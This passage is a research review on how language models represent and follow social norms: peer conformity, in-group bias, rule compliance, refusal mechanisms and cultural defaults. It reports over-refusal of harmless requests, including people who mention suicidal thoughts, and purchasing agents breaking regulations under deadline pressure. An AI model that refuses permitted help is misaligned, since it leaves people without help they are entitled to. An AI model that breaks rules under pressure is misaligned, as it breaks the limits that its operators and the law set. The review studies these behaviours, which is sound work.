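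Placing the wrong answer in a corrupted log produced a rate of 67.7%, and a retrieved reference was as persuasive as the experts. These results count against the explanation that chat models still respond to a speaker because they attribute unlabelled text to the user. In a separate test on two models, describing the text as an unrelated random string reduced the rate from 97% to 52%. Hu and Qu conclude that models treat a repeated answer as evidence, so most of the effect is informational.

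*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 23 larger open-weight models. Four peers who agreed on a wrong answer reversed 22.8% of a model's correct answers on a broad multiple-choice test and 71.0% on questions about obscure facts, which are hard to check by reasoning. On the multiple-choice test, peers who gave a short reason changed 24.9% of answers, while peers who only claimed to be certain changed 18.6%. If models conformed in order to please their peers, the insistent peers might be expected to change more answers than those who gave reasons.

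These studies used questions with correct answers, where informational conformity is most likely. They raise doubts about the conformity that remained in the secret ballot, but they do not explain the effect of the public ballot, because Bito and colleagues repeated the same opinions in both versions. A prompt that listed "Banana" several times without mentioning any people would show how much of the conformity in the secret ballot comes from repetition.

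### Where group pressure enters the computation

Patching gives better evidence about mechanism than difference vectors do. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 humanities questions that it could answer confidently, along with arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. The model switched to a wrong answer on 76% of the questions.

Three anonymous arguments changed 36% of the answers. Adding a line saying that all three agreed raised this to 81%. Naming the models that wrote the arguments had no additional effect.

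The researchers then copied activations from runs without the arguments into runs with them. Patching at layers 10 to 12 did nothing, patching at layer 14 began to restore the correct answer, and patching at layer 18 or later recovered about 97% of the probability that answer had lost. Between layers 14 and 18, therefore, the group's influence reaches the position where the model answers. It arrives through attention, since patching the MLPs in these layers had no detectable effect.

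To find out how the group influences the model, Kumarappan and Mujoo took the 100 sparse autoencoder features that changed most under pressure and reset them to their usual values. The probability of the group's wrong answer fell by 21.9 percentage points. Resetting only the features that pressure had weakened lowered it by 15.6 points, while resetting only the strengthened ones had almost no effect. They conclude that pressure mainly suppresses ordinary reasoning rather than switching on a dedicated mechanism for conformity. But the probability of the correct answer rose by only 3.5 points, and most of the remainder went to other wrong answers. The suppressed features may help the model resist the group's answer without supplying the right one.

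Post-training does not seem to create this tendency. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and post-trained models from four families under three kinds of pressure, and the base models gave in at least as often as the post-trained models in 10 of the 12 comparisons. So a model can follow a group without playing the Assistant. However, the questions were again factual, and nobody has yet used patching to trace the effect of making a vote public.

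### Circuits for "us" and "them"

A model may also describe its own group more warmly than other groups. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) searched for the origin of this bias in the older base models GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They wrote 660 prompts about 165 identities, such as religions, professions and political views, some framed around "we" and others around "they".

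They measured sentiment with a list of 10,219 words that people had rated for happiness. For each prompt, they added up the probabilities of the positive words and the negative words among the model's most likely next words, then averaged the difference:

$$L = \text{mean}(P_{+} - P_{-})$$

The researchers examined edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. Patching hundreds of thousands of edges one at a time would take too long, so they estimated the effect of each:

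$$\text{score} = \left| \nabla L \cdot (a - a') \right|$$

Here $a$ is the edge's output on the original prompt, and $a'$ is its output after the researchers replace the identity with a meaningless word or swap "we" and "they". The gradient $\nabla L$ is the sensitivity of the sentiment measure to a small change at the edge's receiving end. The estimate can be wrong when the difference between $a$ and $a'$ is large.

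The highest-scoring edges were concentrated in the middle and late layers. Prama and colleagues describe the bias as sparse because removing the top 1–5% of edges eliminated most of the total score. Part of this drop is expected, since edges were removed in order of that same score. Patching the top 1% of edges and measuring the bias directly gave smaller effects.

| Model | Reduction in bias, top 1% of edges | Reduction in bias, random edges |
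|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% |

The top edges matter more than random ones, but most of the bias remained after patching. Patching also made the models worse at judging grammar, completing everyday scenarios and predicting ordinary text, so some of the reduction in bias could come from disrupting the models as a whole. Prama and colleagues acknowledge this and do not recommend the method for removing bias.

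Further training also changed which edges were most important. After training on Shakespeare, only 2% of Llama-2's top 300 edges for positive language about "us" were still in the top 300, compared with 92% for GPT-2 Small. Training Llama-3 to be less biased replaced all of its top edges for "us", although 84% of its top edges for the combined bias remained.

The sentiment measure is a weak point. By the study's own definition, the next-word scores were slightly more positive for "they" prompts than for "we" prompts in all four models (0.267 versus 0.233 in Llama-3, for example). The expected bias toward "we" appeared when the models wrote 30 tokens, with "we" texts scoring 0.06 to 0.11 higher, but this may only reflect that people write more cheerfully about "us". The study measures word associations, which a model could have without caring whether a group accepts it.

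*Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) came closer to measuring attitudes. It assigned the model a race, nationality or religion and asked how strongly another person felt an emotion. Llama-3.1-8B predicted stronger feelings for members of its assigned group. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the gap was much smaller, and for religion it reversed under most prompts.

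### Whose majority counts

If conformity were purely informational, an arbitrary group label should make no difference. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested this in 12 open-weight models. Seven peers, labelled as members of the model's own group or another, gave the same wrong answer. The groups were AI systems and humans, different families of models, or "Blue" and "Green". The table compares average conformity with results from a 1990 study of people.

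| | No labels | Own group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, answering immediately | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Models, reasoning first | 6.7% | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| People | 32% | 58% | 8% |

When the models answered immediately, the increase for the model's own group and the drop for the other group were both statistically significant, but the increase was far smaller than in people. The meaningless colours produced the largest drop for the other group, to 4.2%. Reasoning before answering removed most of the effect of the labels.

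In one case, conformity with the model's own group rose to 21.4% when a member of the other group dissented by giving the right answer. This increase is hard to explain as a sensible use of evidence. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, where the peers had no group labels, replacing one of three wrong peers with a correct one reduced the rate of switching from 76% to 5%.

Labels may still affect conformity by suggesting which peers to trust. When Soffer and colleagues described the peers as "safety-aligned", without assigning the model to a group, conformity rose from 13.3% to 19.6%. Describing them as not safety-aligned reduced it to 6.2%. A colour doesn't indicate whether a peer is trustworthy, but models may have learned from human writing that people trust members of their own group.

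Agents can also use a label to decide whose habits to copy. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups repeatedly allocated points to one another. When a scripted history showed an agent's group treating everyone equally, the agent's favouritism almost disappeared. When the history showed its group favouring the other group, the agent did the same. This held in all 15 models. The agents were following what Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, which does not require loyalty to the group.

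### Fines, audits and other people's conduct

Groups also enforce norms by punishing people who break them. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) studied how news of enforcement affects twelve models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. In the scenario, a state environmental regulation favoured certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the penalty and what the assistant knew about other companies, and ran each combination 25 times.

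When the rule was stated neutrally and the penalty was small, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier in 8% of runs. Mentioning that another company had been fined raised the rate to 92%. The same news raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 12% to 80%, but had little effect on GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model. News that another company had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in only two models.

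A fine for someone else suggests that breaking the rule is risky, that the authorities take it seriously, and perhaps that respectable companies follow it. Okamoto and colleagues accept that their result fits all three explanations. Fear of punishment does not explain everything, though. Gemini always complied with a firmly worded rule when the prompt mentioned no penalty, but only 34% of the time when the prompt added a small fine and a low chance of detection. Similarly, a well-known study of daycare centres found that fining parents for collecting their children late led to more late pickups, apparently because parents treated the fine as a price.

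Urgent deadlines had a stronger influence than social signals. When an employee mentioned one, compliance with the neutrally worded rule fell to 9% or less in every model, unless the prompt also contained an explicit instruction to obey the law.

### Expecting too much punishment

To judge the consequences of breaking a norm, a model has to predict how others will react, and models tend to overestimate punishment. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues, including Bicchieri (2026), collected reactions to 450 norm breaches from 871 people and compared them with the predictions of six models. The reactions depended heavily on how well the observer knew the offender.

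| Observer | People expecting no reaction | People expecting direct confrontation |
|---|---|---|
| Family or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Colleague or acquaintance | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

The models predicted too much gossip and verbal confrontation. Some did predict inaction more often for strangers, but their predictions still matched people's less well as social distance increased. When Rai and colleagues asked what observers should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip towards confrontation, while people continued to prefer restraint. The models seem to identify wrong acts more reliably than who is entitled to object to them.

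The participants were American, and some scenarios had only three raters. People may also overestimate how much others punish, in which case the models' predictions are even further from reality. Rai and colleagues suggest that online text contains more outrage than everyday tolerance, or that post-training rewards decisive condemnation, but they tested no base models and so could not separate these causes. A model that predicts harsh reactions might also conform more when its vote is public, but Rai and colleagues and Bito and colleagues tested different models, so we cannot tell from their results whether it does.

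## Taboo words and forbidden requests

People overlook many small breaches of manners, but a single slur can end a career. A model that avoids offence might be responding to an offensive word, an improper topic, or a request its developer trained it to decline. These often occur together, since abusive requests tend to contain abusive words. The invented cases below separate them.

| Case | Offensive word | Improper topic | Request that assistants learn to decline |
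|---|---|---|---|
| A history teacher quotes a slur and asks what it meant in the 1950s | Yes | No | No |
| A dinner guest asks what the host earns | No | Yes | No |
| A courteous user asks for help embezzling from an employer | No | No | Yes |

Models can mistake a delicate topic for a forbidden request. An assistant does this when it declines to engage with someone who mentions suicidal thoughts but hasn't asked for anything harmful. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examines whether such refusals in six open-weight models involve the same representations as refusals of harmful requests.

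### Saying a word and quoting it

A history teacher who quotes a slur mentions the word without using it against anyone. According to *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), moderation software that misses this distinction blocks people who quote abuse to condemn it. People also disagree about whether some slurs are acceptable even in quotation.

Simple cues can often distinguish using a slur from condemning it. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested basic text classifiers on 144 items in mixed Hindi and English. Half used a slur against someone, and the other half condemned the same slur. The researchers masked the slurs, so the classifiers had to rely on nearby phrases such as "don't say". The best one handled 82% of the pairs consistently. A probe of a language model that separates quoted slurs from abusive ones at this rate may therefore be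 detecting little more than words of negation.

### Features for offensive words

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse autoencoder features for toxic language in two base models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They fed in a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms and noted which features activated on the most tokens and which activated most strongly. They then discarded irrelevant features by hand, leaving three to eight for each layer they studied.

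They then steered the models away from one feature at a time, with a strength of 0.5 to 2.5 times the feature's highest activation on the autoencoder's training data. The models continued 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and a classifier scored the continuations from 0 to 1.

| Result | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in toxicity when the features are switched off | about 0.14 | 0.05–0.08 |
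| Toxicity at the strongest steering | near 0 at layer 5 | 0.11 |
| Fluency at the strongest steering | Almost all text incoherent | Little changed |
| Largest drop on any ability test | about 6% | about 2% |

Steering at higher strengths reduced toxicity more than fine-tuning or a prompt did. GPT-2's near-zero score is weak evidence of success, because its output had become incoherent and incoherent text contains few recognisable insults. Gemma's result is better evidence because Gemma stayed fluent. In the ability tests, a model chooses among given answers, which may explain why GPT-2 still did well on them when it could no longer write a sensible sentence.

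The size of the autoencoder also mattered. When Goyal and colleagues steered Gemma using an autoencoder with about 65,000 features instead of 16,000, the best single feature left toxicity 0.062 higher on average. The larger autoencoder had divided toxic language among several narrower features. Steering with all of them together reduced the difference to 0.01.

The researchers also asked the post-trained version of Gemma about the history of a swear word and why slurs are harmful. This time they steered only the tokens on which the features were active. The answers were similar to the unsteered ones, except that some offensive words were censored or altered. The researchers call this the ideal outcome, because the model kept its knowledge of the words but became less likely to use them.

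The evidence for this is limited, because the researchers judged the answers by reading them and this kind of steering does not affect most tokens. The features also responded to a censored word in a history lesson much as they would to an insult, so they seem to track offensive vocabulary rather than the norm about when people may use it.

Recognising toxic language may help a model avoid it. *Aligned Probing*, by Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, studied more than 20 models and found that those with a stronger internal representation of toxicity in their input produced less toxic text. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) identified MLP weights in GPT-2 that push activations along the direction of a toxicity probe, so a direction useful for detecting toxic text can also promote it.

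### Words banned by a game

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word without saying five related words listed on a card. The forbidden words aren't offensive, and a model playing the game has to get the prohibition from its prompt because it wasn't trained to avoid these words.

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) tested two models on 194 Italian cards. When the prompt did not list the forbidden words, 34.0% of Gemma-3-4B's descriptions happened to follow the rules, compared with 91.2% when it did. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, followed the rules 97.4% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 72.2% when it did not.

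The researchers also removed the list from the prompt and steered Gemma away from the sparse autoencoder feature most strongly associated with each forbidden word. Only 55.7% of the descriptions then followed the rules. The researchers used a single short sentence to find one feature per word, so a better choice of features might have worked better. Offensive words may also be easier to suppress because they share something that a few features can capture, whereas the words on a Taboo card are an arbitrary list.

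A model can also break a ban that it has just read. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. If $P_0$ is the probability of the word without the ban, the chance of a violation was roughly

$$p = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

This rises from 5% for a word that the model would never have used to 45% for one that it was certain to use.

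Overlooking the instruction does not seem to cause the violations. Just before answering, the model attended more to the banned word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. Attention shows where a model gets information, but not how it uses that information. The difference appeared in the last six of the 28 layers, where the MLPs pushed harder towards the banned word in failures. Rana confirmed by patching that these layers carry the instruction's effect. Reading an instruction and obeying it therefore depend on different steps, even when the instruction has no moral content.

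### One signal behind many refusals

Post-training teaches assistants to decline some requests. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls this behaviour, and that strengthening it makes models refuse even harmless requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues asked whether this finding applies to every kind of refusal. They collected 11 sets of prompts, including requests for help with crimes, inappropriate topics, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond a model's abilities. They then computed a difference-in-means direction for each set.

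The directions for different kinds of requests were clearly different. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. The directions for unsafe or prohibited content were closer to one another than to those for vague or impossible requests.

Yet steering towards refusal along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect in all three models tested, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. At the reported strength, steering along the direction for inappropriate topics or the one for crime made Gemma refuse every test prompt. The directions differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. One produced brief expressions of confusion, for example, while others produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers. Similarly, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports two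 refusal directions about 75 degrees apart in a Gemma model, and steering that model changed the vocabulary of a refusal without changing the decision.

The difference between an improper topic and a dangerous request therefore has more effect on how these models refuse than on whether they refuse. The activations contain more detail than the decision to refuse uses. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear classifier to distinguish ten kinds of harm, using the same activation from which it computes a single refusal score. The classifier scored 0.937 on a measure where chance is 0.5. But it already scored 0.903 at the first layer, which suggests that much of this detail comes from the words in the request.

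Models may represent refusals of harmless requests differently from refusals of harmful ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that refusals of harmless requests have their own direction, which changes from layer to layer. But the harmless and harmful prompts came from different datasets, so some of the separation could reflect their wording.

### Judging a request and declining it

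A model could refuse a request because it represents the request as harmful, or because the request resembles ones it learned to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished these two causes by examining a model's mistakes. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the end of the prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the instruction.

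When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for requests it accepted. When it wrongly refused a harmless request, its activations first resembled those for other harmless requests, then those for requests it refused. The earlier activations therefore seem to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the later ones whether the model will refuse it.

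To test this, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless instructions, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

The first result is more convincing, because a model about to refuse would be unlikely to output "Certainly". The second is ambiguous. "No" is the correct answer but also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction could have produced it even if the model's judgement had changed. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers accept that their direction may elicit refusal wording more than a decision to refuse.

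Other studies support the separation. *HARC* (2026) reports it in five model families, although its size varies with the layer. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, investigated when it arises, using base and post-trained versions of 18 models. They converted each activation $h$ into scores $z$ for possible next words, then compared a set of refusal words $\mathcal{R}$ with a set of compliance words $\mathcal{C}$:

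$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

An attention module or MLP "writes" refusal to the extent that its output raises this score more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

Probes could already detect harmful prompts in the base models, and post-training did not systematically make them easier to detect. However, the MLPs wrote more refusal after post-training in all 18 pairs, and the median share written in the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. In six reasoning models, harm remained detectable during reasoning, but the MLPs wrote little refusal until the answer began. That timing partly reflects the measure, since words that open a refusal are unlikely to come next in the middle of reasoning. This effect does not explain the difference between base and post-trained models, which persisted in all six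 pairs tested with identical inputs.

A model can also represent harm similarly across languages but refuse harmful requests less consistently in some of them. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) describes this pattern in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. In a middle layer, the harm direction for English had a cosine of about 0.90 with those for five Indian languages. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10.

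Recognizing harm can cause a model to refuse, even though the harm and refusal directions have a small cosine. Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at every step as the model wrote its answer, and it then refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered. It refused 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction instead made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. The researchers conclude that a failure to detect harm does not explain the gap in refusals between languages, but the harm signal was stronger in English, so weaker recognition may be part of the problem.

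### Which moral information refusal uses

A request can be morally wrong without being dangerous, for example because it is disloyal or unfair, and a model may represent this without using it to decide whether to help. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines what information this decision uses in four post-trained models: OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B.

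Three moral directions came from contrasts between moral and neutral texts, which included everyday stories, fables and plain statements. As in OLMo-2, these directions formed early in OLMo-3's training. After 1,000 steps, their cosine similarity to the final base model's directions was already 0.87. Post-training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and they did not change after that.

The refusal direction, by contrast, seems to come mostly from post-training. Its cosine with the base model's direction for the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests was only 0.155, although that is higher than one would expect from unrelated directions (at most about 0.07 in 95% of cases). Joad and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that base models already refuse some harmful requests.

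The main experiment used pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between the two requests and measured the shift towards or away from refusal. The next step was to copy only the part of the difference that lay along $k$ moral directions, taken from a larger set of up to 16:

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{shift from copying only } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{shift from copying everything}}$$

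The same measure for moral judgement used the shift towards approval or disapproval. These are the results for OLMo-3.

| Moral directions copied | $R(k)$ for refusal | $R(k)$ for moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Going from 3 directions to 16 increased the effect on judgement but not on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, while random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on information about harm but not on most of the moral information that the model uses to judge conduct.

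The second half of this conclusion is better supported than the first. About 76% of the effect on refusal came from outside the 16 moral directions, and the harm direction accounted for only a third of the total. Most of what drives refusal therefore remains unidentified and could include the topic or phrasing of a request. The harm direction also had an advantage because it came from pairs of requests, while the moral directions came from stories and statements.

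The sample was also small, with only 42 pairs for refusal. The estimated gap between judgement and refusal was 0.21, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be enough to tell whether the gap is real. The levelling-off for refusal appeared in both the original 23 pairs and the 19 later ones, but the replication added no new pairs for judgement.

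### Differences between model families

Other models gave different results.

| Model | What refusal appears to use | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Harm, but little other moral information | The effect on refusal levels off at about a quarter |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad moral information | Moral directions reproduce 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement; harm alone reproduces 0.59 |
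| Qwen2.5-7B | More than a single harm direction, but how much more is unclear | Moral directions reproduce 0.54 of the effect on refusal and harm alone 0.38, with only 19 pairs |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Probably harm | During reasoning, refusal has a cosine of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with other moral content |

The figures for GPT-OSS are only correlations, because Reblitz-Richardson did not run the copying experiment on that model. The comparison between OLMo and Llama is stronger, but it depends on the layer. In OLMo, the moral directions at layer 12, the layer the Llama figures come from, reproduced 0.43 of the effect on refusal and 0.53 of the effect on judgement. OLMo's refusal still used less moral information than Llama's, but OLMo's gap between refusal and judgement was much smaller than at layer 16.

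The models also settle on a refusal at different points. Llama's decision forms partly before layer 16, while OLMo's can still change there. In GPT-OSS, the written reasoning can change the decision. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused all seven requests tested. The four models differ in size, training data and use of reasoning, so the cause of any of these differences can't be identified from the study.

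The effect of steering along the harm direction also varied between models. In a version of Zhao and colleagues' question test, steering reversed 33% of the replies from a larger Qwen model. An initial effect of 23% in Llama disappeared in a stricter comparison with random directions.

Recognising a taboo and obeying it are thus different computations, though the first can be an input to the second. This counts against a simple feature account in which representing an act as wrong is enough to prevent it. It is compatible with a feature account in which post-training connects the representation to behaviour, and with the combined account. Post-training could also make refusal a habit triggered by certain requests, whatever character the model is playing. A model with such a habit would refuse to help with embezzlement even while playing an embezzler who sees nothing wrong with it.

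## Whose customs count as appropriate

Embezzlement is wrong almost everywhere, but many norms hold only in some places. In Indonesia, a host who receives a wrapped present usually sets it aside to open later. In other countries, the guest would be hurt if the host did so. To judge both hosts correctly, a model must account for the country as well as the act.

Suppose $h(a)$ is the activation for an act $a$, and $h(a, c)$ is the activation when the prompt also names the country $c$. A model could then rate the act in one of three ways:

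$$\text{fixed scale: } w \cdot h(a) \qquad \text{separate scales: } w_c \cdot h(a) \qquad \text{adjustable scale: } w \cdot h(a, c)$$

A fixed scale ignores the country, so it applies one culture's customs to everyone. Separate scales use a different direction for each culture. An adjustable scale uses one direction for all cultures, but the model processes the country first, which changes the activation measured along that direction. Opening the present might then have a projection of +2 in one country and −1 in Indonesia.

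| | Prompt names no country | Prompt names a country |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale | One culture's customs get the highest ratings | Ratings stay the same |
| Separate scales | Ratings depend on which scale is the default | Ratings change, and a probe trained on one culture fails on others |
| Adjustable scale | Ratings follow a default culture | Ratings change, and one probe works for every culture |

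### A direction from English-language judgements

Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, suspected that models judge foreign customs by a largely Western sense of right and wrong. To find that sense in the activations, they trained linear probes on 6,658 short accounts of conduct from the ETHICS benchmark, such as holding a carwash to raise money for a school. The accounts came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and each was labeled for whether the person should have acted that way. The probe's weights gave an ethics direction, which was fitted to labels, unlike the moral direction that Schramowski and colleagues found in BERT.

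The researchers did this for the base and post-trained versions of six models. They then gave the models 1,818 etiquette scenarios based on customs in 75 countries, from a dataset called NormAd. In one, Emily visits her friend Nadia and presents a bouquet with both hands, which is acceptable in Lebanon. The models answered yes or no to whether the conduct was acceptable. For the 943 acceptable customs, the researchers measured how far each model leaned towards rejection:

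$$\text{rejection} = \log \frac{p(\text{no})}{p(\text{yes})}$$

They compared this with the cosine between the scenario's activation and the ethics direction. A negative correlation means the model more often rejected acceptable customs whose activations were less aligned with that direction.

| Model | Correlation in base model | Correlation after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.295 | −0.286 |
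| Llama-2 13B | −0.302 | −0.545 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −0.397 | −0.635 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.498 | −0.696 |
| Gemma-2 2B | −0.095 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.045 | −0.274 |

The direction accounts for about 40% of the variation in rejection in the post-trained Llama-3.1, compared with 16% in the base model. Unlike the other models, Gemma-2 shows little or no correlation in three of its four versions. The Gemma probes were also among the least accurate, at 60–68% on new ETHICS examples, compared with 82% for the post-trained Llama-3.1. Gemma may therefore judge customs as the other models do but represent ethics in a form that a linear probe detects poorly.

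After post-training, Mistral's F1 score for judging foreign customs (a measure of accuracy on the acceptable customs) fell from 0.87 to 0.73, but Llama-3.1's rose from 0.73 to 0.81. Mistral's result fits Ramezani and Xu's suggestion that post-training makes models apply their ethics more rigidly, which one would expect to worsen these judgements. Llama-3.1's score improved even though its verdicts followed the ethics direction more closely.

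The direction also predicted approval of unacceptable customs, with a correlation of 0.709 in the post-trained Llama-3.1, so it predicts approval whether or not approval is correct. Liga and colleagues similarly found that models judge morality and etiquette with largely the same attention heads. The activations came from prompts that asked for a verdict, so the correlation may also partly reflect a "yes" the model had already begun to form.

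NormAd's scenarios don't name the country, so a model that rejects one of these customs was not told that Nadia lives in Lebanon. The results show which customs the models favour by default, but provide little evidence about whether they could adjust if told the country.

That default favours rich countries. Among the acceptable customs, those from North America, Europe and Central Asia were closest to the ethics direction, and those from South Asia, Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa were furthest away. Customs from high-income countries were closest on average, and those from low-income countries were furthest. The regression's 11,316 measurements came from only 943 customs, each measured in 12 models, and only eight of the 75 countries were low-income. Some of the gap could come from differences in topic, if the dataset has more scenarios about meals for one country and about greetings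 for another.

### Eye contact in Poland

In a test that gave models the country, Ramezani and Xu used 1,227 multiple-choice questions from CulturalBench, which covers 45 regions. One question was whether people in Polish culture smile a lot when they meet. According to the benchmark, they nod politely but avoid prolonged eye contact. The model answered that they smile warmly and maintain eye contact, but it correctly answered that Americans use first names or nicknames in friendly settings.

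The American custom was close to the ethics direction and the Polish one was not. Ramezani and Xu suggest that American text leads models to treat avoiding eye contact as rude. Across the benchmark, when the post-trained Llama-2 13B chose a wrong answer, that answer was closer to the direction than the correct one by 0.51 standard deviations. The difference was about 0.2 in Llama-3.1, both before and after post-training, and was not significant in the post-trained Gemma-2 2B.

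A fixed scale would produce the Polish error, but so would an adjustable scale in a model that knew little about Poland and used its default. The direction may also favour pleasant answers, since "smile warmly" sounds nicer than "avoid". To distinguish this preference from Western bias, researchers could add questions where the colder answer is correct for Americans, such as whether strangers chat in a lift. A general preference for warmth would cause errors on these questions too.

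### Whether steering improved the judgements

Ramezani and Xu also tested whether the ethics direction affects verdicts. They added it to the middle-layer activations of the post-trained Llama-2 13B while the model judged NormAd scenarios. The F1 score rose and the model rejected fewer acceptable customs, but it also became more likely to approve unacceptable ones.

F1 can rise without any improvement in judgement, because it ignores correct rejections:

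$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of acceptable customs the model approved, $FN$ the number it rejected, and $FP$ the number of unacceptable customs it approved. In the invented example below, a model judges 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable customs, and steering makes it approve 40 more of each.

| | Acceptable customs approved | Unacceptable customs approved | F1 | Share of verdicts correct |
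|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 50 | 10 | 0.63 | 70% |
| After steering | 90 | 50 | 0.75 | 70% |

A model that answered yes to every NormAd scenario would have an F1 score of 0.683. Steering raised the base Llama-2 7B model's F1 score by 20%, from 0.466. Even if that means 20 percentage points, the steered model scored lower than one that always answered yes. The 13B model started at 0.741, so always answering yes can't explain its gain, but a lower threshold for answering yes still could.

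The experiment shows that the direction influences approval. To show that steering along it also improves cultural judgement, researchers would need to test whether the steered model ranks acceptable customs above unacceptable ones more often. A general tendency to say yes would not produce that improvement.

### Naming the country

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared five GPT models with national surveys and found that the models' values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the prompt named a country or territory, the newer models' answers moved closer to its survey results in 71–81% of cases.

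In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) studied this change inside three post-trained models. They created 9,261 scenarios from descriptions of customs in 75 countries and asked the models what someone should do in each. Two other language models judged whether the advice matched the documented custom. The table shows how often it did.

| Information added to the scenario | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
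|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| The country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| The country and its custom | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| The country and a false custom | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

When the prompt didn't name a country, the advice matched customs in five English-speaking countries 22–26 percentage points more often than customs elsewhere. Naming the country cut this gap to 7–9 points.

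The activations changed in a similar way. Arif and colleagues compared the activations just before the answer with and without the country's name in the prompt. Naming the United States changed them least in all three models, as if an American setting were already the default. The more a country's name changed the activations, the more it improved the advice, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 across countries. The correlations were only slightly lower without the English-speaking countries.

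All the prompts in *The Culture Within* were in English, so an English-speaking country was a reasonable guess. The paper shows a default, but not that it would also apply to someone writing in Thai. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the language of a prompt changes models' moral judgements, although utilitarian reasoning dominated in five of the six languages tested.

The country named in a question seems to affect a model's computation partway through. Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *CulTrace*, trained separate models to describe the activations at each layer in words. When Llama-3.1-8B answered a question about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, the descriptions mentioned Japanese snacks at layers 10 to 14 and Korean ones from layer 18. Across ten cultures, the right culture tended to emerge at later layers if it was less well represented, often after a neighbouring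 or default one. The questions were about facts, not norms, but a similar process could explain why a model gives the default advice for a country it has learned little about.

### When the prompt states a false custom

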